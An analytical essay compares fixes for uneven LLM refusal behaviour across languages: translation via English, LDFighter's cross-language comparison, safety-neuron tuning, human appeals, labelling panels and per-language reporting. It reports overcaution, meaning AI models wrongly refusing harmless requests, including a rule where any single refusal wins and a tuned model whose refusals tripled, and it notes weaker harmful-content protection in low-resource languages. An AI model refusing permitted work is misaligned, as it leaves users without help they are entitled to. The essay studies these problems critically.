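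The bigger concern is that harmful requests might also get more answers with this method. Im and colleagues chose Chinese because GPT-4o-mini refused only 0.44% of their Chinese inputs, and they think the rate is this low probably because the model fails to notice harmful content. They did not test harmful requests. The method is therefore much better suited to a narrow service whose task is known to be harmless, such as a tool for moderators, than to a general chatbot.

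The study also translated only between two languages with plenty of data and tested none with less. Akinode and colleagues' averages suggest how reliable translation would have to be for less-resourced languages. Their eight models answered 39.6% of harmless prompts in English and 28.8% in Yorùbá. If a Yorùbá speaker gets the English success rate when both the request and the answer are translated well enough, and nothing useful otherwise, both translations must work at least 73% of the time to match a direct reply. If the two are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, each translation must work about 85% of the time. For Swahili, where the models answered 37.6% of prompts directly, the figure is about 97%.

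Translation therefore helps most in languages that the model handles poorly and a machine translation system handles well. These conditions seldom occur together, because both systems are trained on text, and a language with too little for one usually has too little for the other. Even in Bengali, which has far more speakers than Yorùbá, Ning and colleagues found errors in most of the machine translations they checked.

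Going through English has the same drawback as switching to it. Many off-target replies would become refusals, and service would probably get worse with GPT-5.2. But users would also get the stronger protection against harmful answers that models usually have in English.

### Comparing answers across languages

*Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* presents LDFighter, which translates a request into a few languages, collects the model's answer in each, and translates the answers into English. It then picks the answer that is most similar, on average, to the others. But if any answer is a safety refusal, LDFighter keeps only the refusals, so the user gets a refusal.

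This treats speakers of every language the same by design, and it protected them well in tests. With three languages, GPT-3.5, Gemini-pro and Llama2-13b answered none of the harmful questions, and Gemma-7b answered 3.33% of them.

The rule on refusals could easily reduce the difference by making service worse for some users. For example, an English speaker could lose a good answer because the model was too cautious in French. If a model refuses 4% of harmless requests in each of three languages, and these mistakes are independent, at least one of the three answers will be a refusal 11.5% of the time. With ten languages, the figure is 34%. Real mistakes overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but adding a language can never reduce refusals under this rule.

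Deciding by majority vote, with a refusal only when at least two of the three answers are refusals, would lower the refusal rate to 0.5% on the same assumptions. But if the model misses 10% of harmful requests in each language, the share that gets through would rise from 0.1% to 2.8%.

The published false-alarm rates are low, but they come from a test of only 30 questions, according to an earlier version of the paper. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-pro had no false alarms, Gemma-7b had one (3.33%) and Llama2-13b had two (6.67%). Even a model with none in 30 questions could have a true rate of about 10%. The questions were also ordinary Google searches, which are much less likely to trigger a refusal than harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

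LDFighter raised average answer quality across languages for all four models. For GPT-3.5 and Gemini-pro, quality was highest when LDFighter used only English and fell slightly as other languages were added. So most of the benefit for these models seems to come from translation into English, and English speakers would probably get slightly better answers without the comparison across languages. Processing a request took 5 to 12 seconds with one language, and each additional language requires more processing.

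The paper recommends comparing answers in high-resource languages. The answer to a question in Wolof about a local custom might then depend on what the model knows in English, French and Russian. If all three answers contain the same foreign misconception, it will look reliable because they agree.

### Tuning components that languages share

*Who Bridges Safety?* describes a method for improving refusals in many languages by changing less than 1% of a model. The method first finds the internal units that matter most when the model refuses harmful requests but not when it answers ordinary ones. It then traces how these units connect from layer to layer, and finds that English shares some of these pathways with other languages. Finally, it trains only the English pathways, using harmful requests and safe replies in English and other languages.

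On one test, tuning cut the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali. The method also helped in languages missing from the training data. Across five such languages, the average share that Gemma-2-9B answered fell from 3.7% to 0.7%.

The effect on wrongful refusals varied. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused.

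| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Qwen's refusal rate more than tripled, although the paper concludes that refusal rates remain comparable to those of the original models. XSTest is in English, so these extra refusals affect English speakers, while much of the extra protection goes to speakers of other languages. This could be a reasonable trade-off, but adding harmless examples to the training data might avoid it.

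It is unclear what happened to wrongful refusals in Swahili or Bengali. The paper tested refusals on exam questions in several languages, and the rates stayed below 0.6%. But such questions, like those in Krasnodębska and colleagues' exam, rarely look dangerous enough to trigger a refusal.

### Handing over to a person

Staff who know the language can review the system's refusals, answering the harmless requests and still declining the harmful ones. This takes staff time, but it corrects wrongful refusals without making the system less cautious, so it avoids most of the trade-off between wrongful refusals and harmful answers.

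Reviewing refusals can take little staff time. Suppose a benefits chatbot receives 10,000 harmless questions a month in Hausa and wrongly refuses 4% of them. If users request a review of a quarter of those 400 refusals, and each review takes five minutes, the office needs about eight hours of a Hausa speaker's time a month. Small offices could share reviewers.

Unlike the other repairs, appeals also supply real requests in the language, which a speaker has judged harmless or harmful. With users' permission, a developer could use them to set a threshold or add training examples. They would not be a representative sample, because confident, persistent people appeal more often. Also checking a random sample of refusals would correct for this.

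An appeal, like the button for reaching a person, should be available to people who got a reply that didn't address their question as well as to those who were refused. Appeals about urgent questions, such as those about medicines, must also be quick.

### Who decides what is harmful?

Each of these repairs depends on someone labelling requests as harmful or harmless. If the labellers don't know the language well, the system learns their misunderstandings, as the detoxified versions of GPT-2 did with African American English.

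Speakers of the languages corrected translations for Akinode and colleagues and disputed labels for Neuwinger and colleagues, but in both projects they checked material that researchers had designed. They did not decide which topics the system should refuse.

The usual starting point is a general list of harms. Krasnodębska and colleagues used the same 14 categories in all 12 languages and had models write the prompts. They acknowledge that such data may miss cultural nuances. They also cite a 2024 project that gathered harmful prompts in eight languages, written or labelled by people, and separated "global" harms from "local" ones. Help with making a bomb is harmful everywhere, but an insult may be dangerous only where people remember the harm it once led to.

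A developer could sensibly set the rules on global harms and ask speakers of each language to identify local ones. Speakers are the best judges of what a phrase means, whether it is a slur and whom it threatens. That knowledge does not give them the same authority to block a whole subject, because blocking it limits other speakers' access to information.

The panel's voting rule also affects what the system refuses. If any member can add a topic to the refusal list, the list will tend to grow until it blocks many harmless questions, but requiring a majority may mean that a small group targeted by abuse never gets protection. A panel could instead require a majority to block a topic but let the targeted group identify slurs, with the developer publishing both lists. The panel should include people from different regions and from minorities within the language community, and the developer should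 pay them.

### Publishing rates for each language

Users and buyers can't tell whether any of these repairs has worked unless developers publish results for each language. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise the common practice of reporting only the difference between groups, which hides each group's rate.

Measuring the rates need not be expensive. If a system wrongly refuses about 5% of harmless requests, 200 prompts give a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Three native speakers, each labelling every reply at one minute per reply, would need 10 hours between them per language, or 600 hours for 60 languages. That is less than four months of full-time work for one person, although checking the translations would add to it. Finding qualified speakers of the smallest languages would probably be harder than paying them.

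A test of this size would detect the large differences that matter most, such as a language in which a third of replies do not address the question. It would not reliably detect a difference of 2 percentage points, so developers should publish the number of prompts with the results. They should also report refusals, deflections and useful answers separately.

Rates of harmful answers are more sensitive, because publishing them would show people with bad intentions which languages have the weakest protection. Researchers already publish such figures for many models, so keeping them secret has limited benefit. A developer could still give the detailed results to regulators and independent testers first, and publish them after fixing the worst failures.

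Published refusal and hedging rates for each language would help a county or hospital choose a model that works for the people it serves. They would also make it harder for a developer to claim support for 100 languages after testing eight. But a developer might tune its model to the published prompts, so testers should keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly. A developer might also stop listing a language in which its model performs badly, even though people would go on using it. Testers should therefore choose languages based on what the system's users speak, whether or not the developer lists them.
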